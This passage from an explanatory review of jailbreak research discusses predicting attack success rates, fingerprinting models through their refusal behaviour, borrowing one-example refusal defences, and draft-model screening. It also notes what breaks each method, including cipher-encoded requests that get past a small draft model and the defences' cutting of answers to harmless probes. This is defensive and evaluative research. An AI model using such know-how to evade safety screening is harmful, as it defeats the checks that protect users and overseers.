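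A simpler estimate for a new model is the average rate of its provider's other models, which needs no probes. The weighted average was more accurate than this with five or more probes. But 12 of the 24 providers have only one model in the collection, and for those the same-provider estimate is the average of all the tested models. The Rasch model, which accounts for how hard each probe is, beat the map alone with ten or more probes. Combining all three sources gave the best results. With five probes, the combination was off by 10.8 percentage points on average and the Rasch model by 12.5.

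A map built only from harmless probes worked about as well as one built from a typical category of harmful ones. Helm and colleagues suggest that testers could assess a model's safety without sending it harmful requests. However, their harmless probes share the style of harmful ones, so the map may partly reflect how readily a model refuses innocent requests that look suspicious. Ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe, might not work as well.

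The method predicts an overall rate, or at most a rate for each category of harm, but not which prompts or attack styles will work. The overall rate also depends on the judge. The average over all models was 51 per cent when a program looked for stock phrases of refusal and 23 per cent when a language model judged the answers. The two judges ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87, so the method is better suited to deciding which models to test first than to estimating how risky a particular model is.

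Predicting the best attack would require much more stable profiles. Chang and colleagues compared 91 attack templates on models they had post-trained themselves. When two models shared a base, the same template was best on both in 67 per cent of pairs. When the bases came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the figure was only 27 per cent.

### Recognising a pretraining run

Identification works far better when two models share a base. Chang and colleagues took base models from 75 pretraining runs, three for each of 25 data recipes, and post-trained each one twice, with the training examples in a different order each time. They kept one profile from each pair as a reference and matched the other to the reference it correlated with most. All 75 matches were correct, whereas guessing would get about one right. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, which still require 1,000 responses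 per model, the method was right 98 per cent of the time on average.

The matching is easy because profiles from the same run are much more alike than profiles from different runs. After correction for noise, the average correlation is 0.984 within a run, compared with 0.811 between two runs of one data recipe and 0.779 between different recipes. Recognising the data recipe is harder because the last two figures are so close. The method named the correct recipe for 24 of 50 base models that were not among the references. That is well above the two expected from guessing, but too unreliable to establish where a model's training data came from.

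A vulnerability profile is therefore a fingerprint of a pretraining run, at least for these one-billion-parameter models, which differed very little in post-training. Chang and colleagues note that they did not test whether this holds across different fine-tunes. When they repeated part of the experiment with other safety data, models from the same run were still much more alike than models from different runs. But both models in each of those pairs had the same safety data, so this doesn't show that a profile persists when the safety training changes.

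An investigator who wants to know whether the hospital's model descends from Larch Chat 1.0 needs the missing test. Matching a fine-tune to its parent may not work, since many of the optimised strings that broke a parent failed on its fine-tunes. But if unrelated candidates correlate with the hospital's model at about 0.8, the true parent only needs a higher correlation than that, not one of 0.98. The investigator would also need a rule for concluding that none of the candidates is the parent. The matching test needed no such rule because the right run was always on the list.

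### Fingerprints from other traces

Earlier methods identified models without measuring attack success. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) used eight queries to tell 42 model versions apart with about 95 per cent accuracy, under system prompts that its classifier had not seen in training. Some queries ask who created the model, and others make a harmful request, because models word their refusals differently and keep that wording under most system prompts. Accuracy was 81 per cent for models left out of the classifier's training and added to its database later.

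Attackers could use such a tool too, to find out which open model they should develop their attacks on.

*TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) addressed a narrower problem, in which a developer suspects that a product secretly uses its model. The developer asks the product for a random number and adds a text string optimised to make only the suspected model give a number chosen in advance. With four-digit numbers, this recognised the right model at least 95 per cent of the time, with false alarms in at most 0.2 per cent of cases. The method works because the strings fail to transfer to other models, which hinders attackers. Strings that worked on a 7-billion-parameter model never produced the chosen number on the 13-billion version from the same family.

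Finding the parent of a modified model is harder. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) took 22 models with a documented parent and used several methods to rank up to 19 candidate parents for each. LLMmap, which was designed to name known versions rather than trace descent, ranked the right parent first in five cases. REEF, which compares internal representations, did so in 15, and the paper's own method did so in all 22. That method makes small edits to multiple-choice questions and compares how each model's probabilities for the four answers shift, so it needs access to those probabilities. The results show that models keep recognisable traces of their parents through further training, but not that their jailbreak profiles alone would identify those parents.

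With access to a model's weights, an investigator can look at refusal inside the model. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, averaged each model's internal representations of harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. At layer *l*, this gives the refusal vector

*r*ₗ = (*h*ₗ − *s*ₗ) / ‖*h*ₗ − *s*ₗ‖,

where *h*ₗ and *s*ₗ are the harmful and harmless averages. The fingerprint is the average of these vectors over the middle layers, and two fingerprints are compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Xu and Sheng matched 76 modified models to six base families without an error. The similarity fell with the kind of modification.

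| Modification | Similarity within the family |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.97–0.99 |
| Adapter | 0.80–0.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merging with another model | 0.67–0.79 |
| Distillation (one model) | 0.53–0.63 |
| Removal of safety training | about 0.5 |
| Pruning (one model) | about 0.3 |
| None (separately trained models) | below 0.1 |

The figures for distillation and pruning come from comparisons with other modified versions of the same Llama model.

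Fine-tuning evidently leaves much of a model's refusal vector in place. But two models with similar refusal vectors may still fail on different prompts, so the vector is not a vulnerability profile. Models that behave identically could also have unrelated vectors, like the rotated copy in Gupta and colleagues' example, so a similarity near zero does not show that two models refuse different things. The method may recognise families mainly because fine-tunes inherit the arrangement of their parent's representations. REEF, which is not specific to refusal, also matched every model to its family in a smaller test by Xu and Sheng.

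### Borrowing a defence

Helm and colleagues also used their map to choose defences. Each defence was a single example of a harmful request and a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. They tried 220 examples on each of 23 models, kept the best one for each, and tested it on other models.

Under the judge that looks for refusal phrases, borrowing from the nearest model on the map lowered the attack success rate by an average of 32.7 percentage points across 30 target models, compared with 28.6 points when borrowing from a model by the same provider. Under the language-model judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points. Behaviour is therefore a slightly better guide than the provider's name, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

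Choosing the right neighbour may not matter much. One example was the best choice for about 40 per cent of the targets. On the 15 targets with the most complete data, giving every model the single best example would have lowered the success rate by 28.2 points, compared with 27.6 for borrowing from the nearest model. A developer would not know in advance which example was best, but testing a few good ones on every model could work as well as a map.

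The defences also reduced answers to harmless probes by about as much as they reduced harmful answers. Of 100 such harmless probes, the share that models answered fell from 73 to 41 per cent with their own best example, or from 68 to 47 per cent as scored by the language-model judge.

Another defence directly uses the transfer of attacks between models. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) had a very small model write 20 draft answers to each prompt before the large model received it. A judge model assessed the prompt with each draft, and the system blocked the prompt if the judge classified more than 15 per cent of the drafts as unsafe. The system can therefore catch an attack on the large model even if the attack works on the small one only some of the time.

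This reduced the rate of missed attacks by 32.4 per cent on average compared with the same judge reading the prompt alone. The reduction was 57 per cent for optimised strings but only 7.7 per cent for AutoDAN, an automated method that writes more natural text. The system also missed 17.4 per cent fewer attacks on average than the judge reading the large model's answer, and it was much faster because the large model didn't have to write one. The results varied widely between attacks and target models.

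The screening does not require the two models to have similar profiles. A small model with little safety training may answer a harmful request whether or not the jailbreak around it has any effect, and its draft then makes the request easier for the judge to recognise. The system let 98 per cent of harmless prompts through, as the prompt-only judge did, but these were general questions about writing and reasoning and did not include innocent requests that resemble harmful ones.

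### What would break each use

A changed system prompt can make a prediction useless. Helm and colleagues gave one small Gemma model 100 system prompts, and its attack success rate ranged from 22.1 to 79.6 per cent. An estimate for Larch Chat 1.0 may therefore be a poor guide to the bank's chatbot, even if the bank has not altered the weights. Probing the finished product solves most of the problem. With 50 probes, the method picked out the most vulnerable of the 100 configurations with a score of 0.86. System prompts can also interfere with identification. TRAP failed under some of them, and Chang and colleagues did not vary the system prompt in their matching test.

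External filters are a more serious obstacle to identification. If a filter blocks a prompt, the tester records a refusal whichever model is behind it, so that prompt no longer helps to tell models apart. Pasquini and colleagues found that replacing only refusals and responses that mention the model's name or maker cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. They recovered most of the loss by switching to other kinds of query, which a method based on jailbreaks cannot do. A filter that rejects unnatural text could defeat TRAP entirely. For prediction, the tester only has to probe the product again when it gets a new filter.

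A model also needs to be probed again after new post-training, because its old position on the map describes the model before that training. A borrowed defence needs retesting for the same reason, on harmless prompts as well as attacks. Whether the model can still be identified depends on the method. Refusal vectors remained recognisable even after a model's safety training was removed, but matching by jailbreak profile is untested across different post-training recipes.

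Draft screening is less sensitive to such changes, because the small model and the judge stay the same when the large model gets a new system prompt or new training. It would fail against attacks that only the large model can interpret. If a request is written in a cipher that neither the small model nor the judge can decode, all 20 drafts may be harmless nonsense, and the judge will let the prompt through. Cai and colleagues did not test encoded requests. As large models learn to decode more kinds of disguised text, a small draft model will miss more of the attacks that work on them.
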